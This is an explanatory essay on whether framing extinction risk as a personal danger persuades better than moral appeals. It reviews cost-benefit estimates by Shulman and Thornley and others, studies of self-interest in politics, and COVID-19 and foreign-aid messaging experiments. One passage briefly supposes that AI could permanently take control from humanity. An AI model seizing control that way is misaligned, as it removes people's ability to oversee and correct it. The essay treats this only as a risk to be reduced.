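Even someone who badly wants to avoid extinction may have no selfish reason to help prevent it. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, that safety researchers can together remove a tenth of that risk, and that one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the work. The chance that this researcher makes the difference is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

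If a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone, their work saves 7,000 lives on average in a world of 7 billion people, an extraordinary achievement for one career. But it lowers the researcher's own risk of death by only one in a million, or one micromort. The reply that made this objection to the Microsoft organiser concluded that AI safety is a very poor choice of career for someone who cares only about their own life. A selfish person would consider it only if their chance of making the difference were about 1%, or 10,000 times higher.

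According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of saving one life was $11.8 million in 2021. At that rate, avoiding a micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is worth about $12. Including four family members raises the reward for a whole career from about $12 to about $60.

The self-interested case for reducing existential risk faces a free-rider problem. Everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they helped create it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Shulman and Thornley accept that working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest, even though many would benefit from one.

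The usual answer is that governments can act for everyone at once. If Congress raises taxes to pay for safety, each taxpayer's contribution comes with everyone else's. Shulman and Thornley's proposed programme would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years and, on their cautious assumptions, give each American about $1,960 worth of safety. Paying $1,200 alone would achieve almost nothing, but a selfish citizen should still want a law that makes everyone pay. A single vote is also unlikely to change the result, but voting takes very little effort, and telling a pollster or a representative that one supports the law takes even less.

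A self-interest frame is therefore better suited to winning support for a policy than to recruiting researchers or donors. However, another reply noted that fear for themselves and their families seems to motivate some productive AI safety researchers, even if the arithmetic doesn't support it. But someone has to campaign for a policy before the public can vote for it, and Shulman and Thornley expect this to fall to people willing to make sacrifices for others. They think longtermists are well suited to the job.

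### What is safety worth to people alive today?

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They used cost-benefit analysis, a standard method in American regulation that compares a policy's cost with what citizens would pay for its benefits. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

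Their starting point was Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, 3% for one caused by an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.83,

which leaves a 17% risk of at least one. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, because a 98.15% chance of safety repeated ten times gives 83%. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people over the next decade, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would kill at least five in nine. Each American's risk is then 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. Allowing for those who will die of something else first, it is about 1%, which Shulman and Thornley put at roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

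These inputs are informed guesses, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative. An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill 5 billion people, since AI could permanently take control from humanity and leave most people alive. Counting all of Ord's 10% as mass death may overstate the number of deaths. But his 3% for pandemics leaves out any that would kill billions but allow humanity to recover.

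Shulman and Thornley then cost a ten-year programme of prevention. The items add up to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Almost all of it would go on measures against biological threats, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and for AI safety and governance.

They then assume that the programme would reduce the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. They defend this by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything known about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Each American's risk of death would fall by five-ninths of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million, that would save 181,500 lives on average.

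To put a value on those lives, Shulman and Thornley use $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. The estimate doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for this sum. American agencies derive such figures mainly from the extra wages that people demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. The total is $1.27 trillion. Governments give less weight to benefits that arrive later, so the calculation treats all the costs as immediate and all the benefits as ten years away, and discounts the benefits by 7% a year:

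$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost.

Most of these choices make the programme look worse than it might be. The value per life is the lowest in the official range, the discount rate is the highest that the government's regulatory office recommends, and foreign lives count for nothing. The exception is the 0.1-point reduction, which rests on the judgement of the two writers. They regard it as cautious, and consider 0.5 points a better estimate. Changing only this number has a large effect:

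| Reduction in risk over the decade | Benefit to all Americans | Benefit to those alive in 2025 | Return to those alive per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $65 billion | $52 billion | $0.13 |
| 0.05 points | $323 billion | $258 billion | $0.65 |
| 0.1 points | $646 billion | $517 billion | $1.29 |
| 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $6.46 |

For Americans alive today, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. Ord's estimates are used only to show that a reduction of this size is plausible. If the total risk is 1.85% per decade, a reduction of 0.1 points means removing about a twentieth of it. A sceptic who thinks the total risk is ten times smaller would have to believe that the programme could remove more than half of it.

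The case for the pandemic spending doesn't depend on such forecasts. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, a risk of 1% a year. Reducing that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, but AI spending is a tiny share of the budget. Using the same values, $10 billion of AI spending is worth its cost to Americans alive today if it reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. That is a low threshold, though nobody can measure whether a particular research programme has met it.

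The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which models a purely selfish person. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. How much to spend then depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's main scenario has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending in this scenario is 15.8% of output a year.

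Jones also varied his assumptions at random. The best amount to spend averaged more than 8% of GDP, and in most cases it was at least 1%, or about $850 per American per year. Spending nothing was best only when the risk was low and the money did little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%. But that model assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, and the planner is not purely selfish.

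### Does longtermism ask for too much?

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments *should not* base their policy on longtermism, because its best-known argument "overshoots". If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies enormous sacrifices now. A government that took this seriously might pay scientists to abandon any slightly dangerous research, or build permanently isolated underground colonies. If it funded this by raising taxes and cutting pensions and medical care, voters would remove it from office. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay.

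In their view, longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit. The cheapest and most effective precautions already pass the cost-benefit test, and each new precaution tends to achieve less than the one before. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak, and an outbreak has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, so the combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first number would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Better monitoring that then halves the second number would reduce it by only another 0.25 points.

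Toby Ord disagreed that longtermism overshoots. Many people believe that everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, without concluding that a government may demand unlimited sacrifices from its citizens to help foreigners. A longtermist can likewise believe that people matter equally whenever they live, and still accept limits on what the present generation must give up. Ord also pointed out that not all concern about extinction comes from counting future lives. Some people see humanity as a partnership between generations, and don't want theirs to be the one that ends it after 10,000 generations. His own proposals were modest. He had suggested that the world raise its spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output.

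Ord replied that the charge applied only to the argument from the enormous number of future lives. Other longtermist arguments, such as the appeal to respect for a chain of generations, may not overshoot, but a government can't use them to work out how much risk a project must remove for each billion dollars it costs. Ord's objection therefore succeeds against the broader claim that longtermists must favour extreme policies, but the narrower point about budgets stands.

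Self-interest and longtermism sometimes support different policies. A refuge that keeps a few thousand people alive after a catastrophe is worth little to everyone else, but it could save humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley would therefore let longtermists try to persuade the public, and have the government fund refuges only to the extent that citizens want them. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. A moral appeal would still have a role, but for a much smaller budget.

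### Are present lives enough to make extinction the priority?

A government can have good reason to spend more on a problem that isn't the best use of a donor's money. The forecaster Eli Lifland raised this difficulty in August 2022, when posts like Alexander's were popular. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, made rough estimates of what it costs to save one life if only people alive today count:

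| Cause | Estimated cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | $375 |
| Animal welfare (equivalent of one human life) | $450 |
| Preventing a biological catastrophe | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as mosquito nets | $4,500 |

The AI figure is based on the assumption that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save an expected 8 million lives for $3 billion, or $375 per life.

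AI safety looks 12 times as cost-effective as mosquito nets in this table, but Lifland was sceptical because he thought many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. Charities have measured what nets achieve, while the AI estimate depends on a guess about research that might not work. If the research were a twelfth as effective as he assumed, the advantage would disappear. Commenters on his post added that the first billion dollars probably achieves much more than later billions, and that most people alive today will die within a century anyway, so a catastrophe late in the century would kill fewer of them. Lifland concluded that, without counting future generations, reducing extinction risk was roughly level with other good causes.

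This is compatible with Shulman and Thornley's result, because the two calculations use different standards. Their programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which is well worth it for a government that values each life at $7 million or more. It would save 5 million people worldwide on average, at about $80,000 per life, far more than it costs to save a life with mosquito nets. The AI part of the programme might do much better than this average, but the calculation doesn't estimate it separately. American taxpayers can therefore have good reason to fund the programme while a donor who cares equally about everyone alive today gives to a malaria charity.

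Alexander replied that ordinary people don't make decisions with such tables and wouldn't stop to calculate if offered a choice between protecting everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. He added that what limited longtermism he had came from a feeling that human extinction would be worse than even many billions of deaths.

Lifland thought it somewhat dishonest to say that future people make no difference to the case for reducing existential risk if the speaker's own priorities depend on them. He advised starting with the danger in the coming decades, then explaining that preventing it could also give humanity a long future, perhaps by comparison with climate change, where people already worry about later generations. He felt most strongly about this when the listener might devote a career to the problem. He was less sure that donors needed the whole explanation, and less sure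 still about policymakers.

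## Do appeals to self-interest persuade better than moral appeals?

The proposal to present extinction as a personal danger depends on the assumption that people respond more readily to a threat to themselves than to a duty to others. Political scientists and psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly on subjects such as taxes, health care, pandemics and climate change. Most of their evidence concerns private self-interest, meaning a stake that only some people have, such as an unemployed person's stake in unemployment benefits. The case for preventing extinction relies instead on shared interest, because everyone is at risk and nobody can protect themselves alone.

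### Do personal stakes shape political opinions?

Researchers usually test whether self-interest drives opinion by comparing people who would gain from a policy with people who wouldn't. If it does, Americans without health insurance should support a national scheme much more than others do. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed this research in *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991) and concluded that personal stakes usually predict policy views only weakly. Ideology, party and racial attitudes predicted American voters' opinions on unemployment, health insurance and school busing far better than their own circumstances did. In surveys from 1972 to 2004, the same was true of opinions on guaranteed jobs and national health insurance.

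Sears and Funk allowed for exceptions when the stakes are large and clear. In 1978, for example, Californian homeowners with steep property-tax bills had an obvious reason to vote for Proposition 13, which capped property taxes, and homeowners supported it more than renters did.

The psychologists Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban think people's political views follow their self-interest more often than is commonly claimed. In ProSocial World's *we like to think people vote against their self interest*, they checked the common claim that unemployed people don't particularly favour policies that would help them. In a large, representative American dataset, about three-quarters of unemployed people thought the government should provide a decent standard of living for the unemployed, compared with less than half of full-time workers. More than half of the unemployed wanted higher spending on unemployment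 benefits, as did about a quarter of full-time workers.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, argue that other scholars defined self-interest so narrowly that it could hardly matter. On the usual definition, an unemployed person who supports unemployment benefits is self-interested, but a member of a religious minority who opposes religious discrimination is serving a group, though both policies help the supporter and many strangers in the same position. Weeden and Kurzban also count non-financial benefits as self-interest, along with benefits that may come years later, such as unemployment insurance for someone who now has a job.

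In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that simple comparisons between groups prove little, because the groups differ in other ways. He said he would accept his opponents' case if they controlled for standard variables such as ideology and found that those variables had small effects and that the effects of self-interest shrank by less than 25%.

Whether it is fair to control for ideology when testing the effect of self-interest depends on where ideology comes from. If poorer people move to the left partly because left-wing policies would help them, then self-interest affects opinion partly through ideology, and controlling for ideology hides part of that effect. But if people take their politics from their parents, along with much of their social position, then leaving ideology out makes the influence of family look like self-interest. These two possibilities are hard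 to separate using survey correlations.

An experiment can separate self-interest from closeness to a group. *Carving Out*, an American Political Science Review article summarised by PoliSciData, used policies that apply to people of some ages and exempt others. Two people of similar age may feel equally close to older Americans as a group, so if only one of them stands to lose money, a difference in their reactions points to self-interest. The experiment found clear self-interest effects among older Americans who faced possible cuts to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65. Responses to a hypothetical student debt relief plan showed a similar tendency.

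Self-interest matters most when a loss is large, easy to understand and nearly certain, as a Medicare cut would be if the law passed. For most people, the risk of extinction meets only the first condition. Experts disagree about how likely extinction is, and nobody can say how much a particular law would reduce the risk. Even Kurzban accepted, in Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think*, that self-interest may not matter on subjects far removed from everyday concerns.

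### People overestimate how selfish others are

In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner published experiments that compared people's own motives with the motives they attributed to others. In the best-known one, the share of participants willing to donate blood was 63% without payment and 73% with a payment of $15, a difference that could be due to chance. But the participants estimated that only 32% of their peers would give blood for free, according to *startling differences between humans*, an essay on the blog Experimental History.

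In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 800 Americans and 799 British people. Participants again overestimated the effect of payment on blood donation, by just under 0.6 standard deviations in both countries. They overestimated how much being a smoker affects people's views on smoking policy by 0.75 to 0.84 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

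These results are compatible with Weeden and Kurzban's, since self-interest can affect people's views even if they exaggerate its influence. But campaigners who predict by intuition that the public will care about a danger only if it threatens them personally may be overestimating self-interest, as Miller and Ratner found people do.

Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argued that Western cultures treat self-interest as the motive people *ought* to have, so people act and speak as though they care more about their material interests than they do. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, explains how this could work. People readily believe someone who admits to a selfish motive, but an unselfish explanation can sound naive or raise suspicions of a hidden agenda. People who want to help therefore look for a selfish excuse. For instance, charities often raise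 more by offering candles in return for a donation than by simply asking. The donors wouldn't buy the candles in a shop, but the exchange lets them be generous without having to explain why.

The same norm may keep people out of politics. Ylikoski describes research by Ratner and Miller which found that personal stakes predict what people do about a cause better than they predict what people think of it. Ratner and Miller think this is because people with no stake feel it isn't their place to take part, even when they agree. If so, a self-interest frame could lead people who already agree to act. For example, someone who worries about future generations might find it easier to go to a meeting as a parent concerned for their own children.

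Weeden and Kurzban believe almost the opposite, that people serve their own interests and then insist they are acting on principle. Perhaps it depends on the setting. A person may want an excuse for an unusual act of kindness, but a principle to justify a vote that saves them money.

### What the COVID-19 experiments found

Pandemic advice is a useful test because the same precaution protects both the person who takes it and the people they meet. Jordan and colleagues ran one experiment in March 2020 and another two days later. In both, intentions to take precautions were higher after the community message than after the personal one. Across the 1,930 Americans who read a message in either experiment, these intentions averaged 82.5 out of 100 after the community message and 79.9 after the personal one.

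That is a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the reader of the community message would have firmer intentions about 55% of the time. By late April the gap had disappeared. None of the messages significantly changed how threatened people felt, so the researchers suspect the messages worked by making precautions seem more important for preventing harm.

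The newsletter experiment in December 2020 measured behaviour by tracking clicks on a link to a contact-tracing app. Among subscribers who opened the email, 6.3% clicked after the personal message, 6.6% after the message about others, and 7.3% after the combined one, a rate about a sixth higher than for the personal message. The randomisation was imperfect because the publisher assigned messages by surname and sent each version on a different day.

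Jordan and colleagues also reviewed nine similar studies by other teams. Four gave some evidence that messages about protecting others worked better, four found no clear difference, and one found that these messages worked worse. In the United States, Capraro and Barcelo tested messages about the threat to "you", "your family", "your community" and "your country", and only "your community" made people significantly more willing to wear a mask. In Denmark, Falco and Zaccagni found that only reminders about "you" and "your family" made people more willing to stay at home. French researchers found no difference in effect between posters that stressed the reader's own safety and posters that stressed other people's.

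Banker and Park ran a field experiment with Facebook advertisements that linked to official health advice. "Protect your community" drew fewer clicks than "protect yourself", while "protect your loved ones" did as well as "protect yourself". Protecting loved ones counts as self-interest here, so both self-interest appeals drew more clicks than the community appeal. This was one of the few studies to record behaviour instead of intentions.

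A message that changes people's intentions may not change their behaviour. The Danish reminders had no significant positive effect on whether people later said they had stayed at home, although many participants had dropped out by then. In a Japanese study that surveyed the same people four times, messages about others did at least as well as messages about the self, but their effects on reported behaviour were weaker and faded sooner than their effects on intentions.

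Many people have both motives. *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction* cites a survey in North America and Europe in which more than 80% of respondents said they kept their distance to protect themselves and to protect others. A message about one motive may tell people something they already believe, which could be one reason the differences between the two kinds of appeal are so small.

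### A danger that everyone shares

The community message mixes concern for others with the reader's own interest, and the same ambiguity affects another of Jordan and colleagues' findings. They asked people how much the virus threatened them personally and how much it threatened their community, then used both answers to predict intentions. In the second March experiment, with perceived personal threat held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived community threat went with a rise of about 0.5 standard deviations in intentions. The equivalent figure for personal threat was only 0.07.

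The researchers take this as a sign of concern for others. It may also reflect shared interest, since an outbreak that closes schools and fills hospitals harms everyone nearby, including healthy people who would probably survive an infection. Better evidence of altruism comes from 1,522 people who had taken part in experiments between 2012 and 2018 in which they could split real money with a stranger. Those who had given away more had firmer intentions to take precautions in 2020, though the link was weak.

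Shared danger may also motivate people by making them feel jointly responsible. Ceylan and Hayran (2021), in *Message Framing Effects on Individuals' Social Distancing and Helping Behavior*, suggest that messages about others work this way, because one person's precautions do little unless most people take them. They expected this to matter most for people who were less afraid of the virus, who are also the least likely to be moved by a warning about personal danger.

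Surveys of self-interest are very limited evidence about how people would respond to a danger everyone shares. Researchers detect self-interest by comparing people who have a stake in an issue with people who don't, but extinction would affect everyone. Younger people would lose more years of life, but they also differ from older people in many other ways, so comparing age groups wouldn't isolate self-interest. The weak correlations that Sears and Funk reported are therefore not evidence that people would ignore a threat to everyone. Weeden and Kurzban reported stronger correlations, but mostly for policies that help some groups more than others, so their results don't show that people would respond to such a threat.

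Weeden and Kurzban define self-interest broadly enough to include supporting a law because it would protect everyone, including oneself. Most researchers use a narrower definition that covers only short-term economic benefits to a person and their family, which excludes this motive. Two campaigners could therefore agree on the best message about extinction and still disagree about whether it appeals to self-interest.

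The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest parallel in this research, but people in March 2020 could make themselves safer by washing their hands, even if nobody else did. People who are warned about an engineered pathogen that has not been released, or an AI system that does not yet exist, have no equally simple way to protect themselves. They can support a policy, but the COVID-19 experiments mostly measured private precautions.

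### Money, safety and mixed motives

Self-interest also covers very different things. *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning* (Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues, 2013) studied drivers, who can save fuel by keeping their tyres properly inflated. The researchers first tested how each appeal would affect people's self-image by asking them to imagine a petrol station sign that gave either saving money or protecting the environment as the reason to check their tyres (Chicago Policy Review, *A Different Kind of ‘Green’ Motivation in Environmental Campaigns*).

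The researchers then put sandwich boards at a real petrol station and offered coupons for a free tyre check. The board that mentioned the environment did best, according to the University of Groningen (2012), followed by a board that mentioned safety and one that gave no reason. Nobody took a coupon from the board with a question about whether drivers cared about their finances. Bolderdijk thinks this is because most people would rather see themselves as green than stingy.

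Nobody responded to the money appeal, but the true response rate could still have been above zero. If 300 drivers had passed the board, for example, a true rate of 1% would have produced no takers about one time in twenty. The savings from a tyre check are also small, and Chicago Policy Review limits the finding to cases like this. A heat pump grant worth thousands of pounds might work very differently.

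The safety board is the more relevant comparison for campaigns about catastrophic risk. Staying alive is at least as self-interested a motive as saving money, but it doesn't make anyone look stingy. The safety appeal did better than the money appeal but didn't beat the moral one. Moral reasons may also influence other behavior. Environmental reasons for sharing a car may encourage people to recycle too, but mainly when personal benefits aren't mentioned alongside them. This fits William MacAskill's worry that people who join a cause out of self-interest won't move on to the next problem.

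Campaigns can also appeal to both self-interest and altruism, as Claire Zabel proposed for existential risk. However, *Mixed Reasons, Missed Givings* (2012), by Daniel Feiler, Leigh Tost and Adam Grant, found that requests for donations brought in less when they gave both selfish and altruistic reasons than when they gave only one kind. The researchers concluded that mixing the reasons makes people notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and that they resist.

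Mixed motives can also damage a person's reputation. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe "tainted altruism", an effect Newman and Cain reported in 2014, in which observers judged people who acted from both altruistic and commercial motives to be less ethical than people who acted from purely selfish ones. This could hurt a company that advertises its product as a gift to humanity. The risk is smaller for a campaigner who warns of a danger to everyone, unless the campaigner also sells a remedy for it.

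In Jordan and colleagues' COVID-19 results, by contrast, the combined message did about as well as the others or better. This may be because donors normally give something up for someone else, so a promise of personal benefit looks like a sales technique. Precautions against infection protect both the person and the community, so a message that mentions both is accurate. If this explanation is right, mixing motives is less likely to backfire in appeals for pandemic prevention than in appeals for mosquito nets.

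### Which moral argument, and how much difference can it make?

Moral appeals vary as much as selfish ones. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer study moral reframing, which means arguing for a position using the audience's values instead of the speaker's own. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they noted that most environmental messages are about harm and care, which liberals in the United States tend to stress more than conservatives. When they described pollution as contaminating something pure, conservatives became about as supportive of environmental protection as liberals.

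Their *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) extended this to other subjects. Conservatives were more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Few people argue this way on their own. When the researchers asked liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives, fewer than one in ten appealed to conservative values, and conservatives writing for liberals appealed to liberal values no more often.

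Audiences also differ in how they respond to appeals to self-interest. Luttrell and Petty, whose experiments Jordan and colleagues reviewed, found that arguments about protecting others were relatively more persuasive to Americans who already saw public health as a moral issue. So when a study finds no average difference between a moral frame and a self-interest frame, some people may have responded more to one and others to the other, or neither frame may have had much effect.

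Research on climate policy gives reason to expect little from either kind of appeal. Climate change resembles existential risk in that everyone shares the danger and no individual can remove it, and campaigners have tried many ways to make it feel more personal. In *Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath compared the usual justification, reducing the risks of climate change, with three others: new technology and green jobs, stronger communities, and better health. Supporters of these alternatives had hoped that more personal benefits would persuade people who were unmoved by the climate argument.

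In two survey experiments with a total of 1,675 participants, the alternative justifications did not reliably increase support. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, but a large one is unlikely. Bernauer and McGrath advised campaigners to keep reducing climate risk as their main argument, because it was unclear whether the other justifications added anything.

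## How does framing affect support for fighting global poverty?

Politicians and campaigners make several moral arguments for aid, and they also appeal to taxpayers' self-interest. The self-interested case is less obvious than it is for climate change, because poverty in distant countries doesn't threaten most taxpayers.

### Duty, justice, meaning and the national interest

Peter Singer argues from duty that a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He thinks people in rich countries have the same duty to strangers abroad whose lives they could save at a similar cost. The philosopher Mouser (2023) explains in *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism* that distance is irrelevant if help works as well at ten thousand miles as at ten yards. Mouser also notes that Singer sometimes appeals to the giver's own needs. In a 2015 book, Singer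 observed that people with comfortable lives look for meaning and that many find it in effective altruism. That is a self-interested reason to give, though probably only for people who already care about strangers.

Other philosophers, notably Thomas Pogge, treat poverty as an injustice. They argue that if rich countries help keep others poor, through past conquest or the trade rules they write today, they owe something closer to compensation than charity. The blogger kbog (2019), in *Should we talk about altruism or talk about justice?*, worried that this argument can weaken support for aid, because people who think in terms of justice tend to criticise aid for not fixing everything. Commenters replied that demands for justice have spread much further than appeals to altruism. One cited a review of psychological research which found that more people join a collective effort when campaigners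 present the problem as an injustice. Neither side had evidence about aid itself, and none of the experiments described below included an appeal to justice.

The argument from national interest is that aid stops epidemics before they spread, creates trading partners and wins allies who might otherwise turn to China. Researchers have directly compared this argument with the altruistic one.

### Helping us or helping them?

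In late 2018 Terence Wood and Chris Hoy ran an experiment with more than 4,000 Australians, described in *What's more effective in raising support for aid* (Devpolicy Blog, 2019). One group read nothing, and each of the others read one of four versions of a short newspaper-style article about an Australian project to improve health security in the region. The basic version gave a few facts and an academic's endorsement. Each of the other three added one claim, either that the project would keep epidemics out of Australia, that it would help people in developing countries, or that it made Australia a global leader.

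All four articles raised approval of giving aid by roughly 10 percentage points and reduced the share of people who thought Australia gave too much by a similar amount. The framing hardly mattered for either result. It mattered more for the share who thought Australia gave too *little*, which only the national-interest and altruistic articles significantly increased, by about 5 points. The difference between those two articles could be due to chance, but only the national-interest article did significantly better than the basic one. The published version, *Helping Us or Helping Them?* (Wood and Hoy, 2022), concluded that only appeals to the national interest could reliably convince people that their country gave too little.

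The altruistic article also had a credibility problem, since 45% of its readers still thought the project's purpose was to help Australia. Among people who believed the motive given in their article, the altruistic version did best overall. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people who believe a government is being kind probably liked aid more to begin with, so the groups differ in more than the article they read.

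*The Effect of Geostrategic Competition on Public Attitudes to Aid* (Wood, Hoy and Pryke, 2020) tested how rivalry with China affects support for aid, in a 2019 experiment with 2,001 Australians. Some read a measured report that China had become an important donor to the Pacific islands, and others read a more alarming one that mentioned military bases. Both reports made people less likely to want aid cuts and more likely to want aid focused on the Pacific, and the alarming one moved opinion by about 10 points. Readers also became less likely to say that aid should mainly serve Australia's interests, even though rivalry with China might seem a selfish reason to give. An experiment with 1,147 New Zealanders had similar results, although the last effect could be due to chance there. The researchers suggest that people may have seen China as a threat to the islanders more than to themselves.

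Europeans also responded to arguments about influence. *Filling the Void* (Bayram, Reinsberg and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,220 Germans and Austrians in July 2025, asking how their governments should respond to recent aid cuts by the United States or Britain. The respondents then read that the cuts were a chance for their own country, or for China, to gain influence, and answered again. The share who wanted more aid rose from 12% to 18%, and the share who wanted less fell from 36% to 31%. It made little difference which country had cut its aid or which stood to gain. Everyone read one of these messages, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their answers just from being asked twice.

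### What happens when people learn how small the aid budget is?

*Budgetary Illusions* (Goldberg and Woodworth, 2026) reports that for more than three decades, the typical American has guessed that foreign aid takes up 20% to 25% of the federal budget. The true figure has been about 1% or less. Until 2010, pollsters also asked what the share should be, and the typical answer was about 10%. Taken literally, this means Americans wanted ten times as much aid. But they overestimate most other parts of the budget too, so some may just be bad at judging percentages.

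The obvious remedy is to tell people the real figure. Reuben Hurst, Taylor Tidwell and Darren Hawkins tested this low-cost argument against others in two experiments, which they summarised for Good Authority, a political science site. In the first, about 3,000 American users of Mechanical Turk read one argument for or against aid, with five supporting facts, or read nothing. The arguments in favour were that aid is cheap, works, could do good in future, serves American interests and is badly needed. The most persuasive were that it is cheap and that it is badly needed. In the second experiment, with about 1,300 people whose mix of age, education, sex and ideology resembled the country's, the low-cost argument had a very large effect.

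Other researchers have had mixed results with the same idea. KFF (2025), a health policy organisation, asked Americans for their opinion, told them the true figure, and then asked again. *Can Information Change Public Support for Aid?* (Wood, 2018) describes three randomised experiments run in late 2015, each with about 1,000 Australians.

| Who | What they learned | Said "too much" without the information | Said "too much" with it |
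|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (Hurst and colleagues) | Five facts about how little aid costs | 67% | 28% |
| Americans, February 2025 (KFF) | Aid is about 1% of the federal budget | 58% | 34% |
| Australians, 2015 (Wood) | Aid is just under 1% of federal spending | 39% | 40% |
| Australians, 2015 (Wood) | Aid has shrunk relative to the economy since 1971 | 40% | 36% |
| Australians, 2015 (Wood) | Britain has raised its aid and gives far more relative to its income | 40% | 28% |

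In an older KFF telephone poll, the share of Americans who said "too much" fell from 56% to 28%. Wood suspects that those respondents changed their answers partly because an interviewer had just shown them to be wrong. That explanation is weaker for the 2025 poll, which most people answered online, and it can't explain the result of Hurst and colleagues' experiment, where people read the facts without guessing first. But that experiment told people more than the size of the budget. They also read that the United States lags far behind the countries that meet an international aid target, which is much like the comparison with Britain that worked in Australia. Australians also had less to learn about the size of their aid budget. In 2015, only about a third of those who thought they knew its size overestimated it by a factor of five or more, whereas more than half of Americans in KFF's 2025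 poll put theirs above 10%.

Ignorance is only part of the reason Americans want to cut aid. In *Trust in government and American public opinion toward foreign aid*, Macdonald found that among the roughly four in ten Americans who knew in 2020 that aid was a small part of the budget, 38% wanted to cut aid and 12% wanted to increase it. Party also matters more than it used to. In 2000, Democrats and Republicans who thought the country spent too much on aid were about equally likely to keep that view after learning the true figure. By 2025, Goldberg and Woodworth report, 62% of these Republicans kept it, compared with 34% of the Democrats. One American quoted in PBS's *Where U.S. adults think the government is spending too much* objected that "Americans need to worry about Americans", an objection to whom the money helps that correcting the spending figure doesn't address.

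### Did the national interest protect American aid?

Donald Trump proposed cutting foreign aid by a third in his first term, but Congress refused (Good Authority, *Democrats and Republicans really disagree on U.S. foreign aid*, 2025). On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, he ordered a 90-day review of all aid. His administration then froze payments and set out to end more than 90% of contracts at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American development programmes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called aid "the least popular thing government spends money on" (Devex, *Foreign aid is an easy political target. But do Americans want it gone?*).

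The Rockefeller Foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026) describes a rush of articles that defended aid by citing national security, economic benefits and the moral case for helping people less fortunate. The advocacy group National Security Action reported in *American Public Opinion on Trump’s Foreign Aid Cuts* (July 2025) that 81% of voters worried that the cuts would cause more starvation, 77% that they could lead to more pandemics, and 73% that China would gain influence. The moral worry was slightly more common than the self-interested ones, but people readily say they are worried about whatever a pollster mentions.

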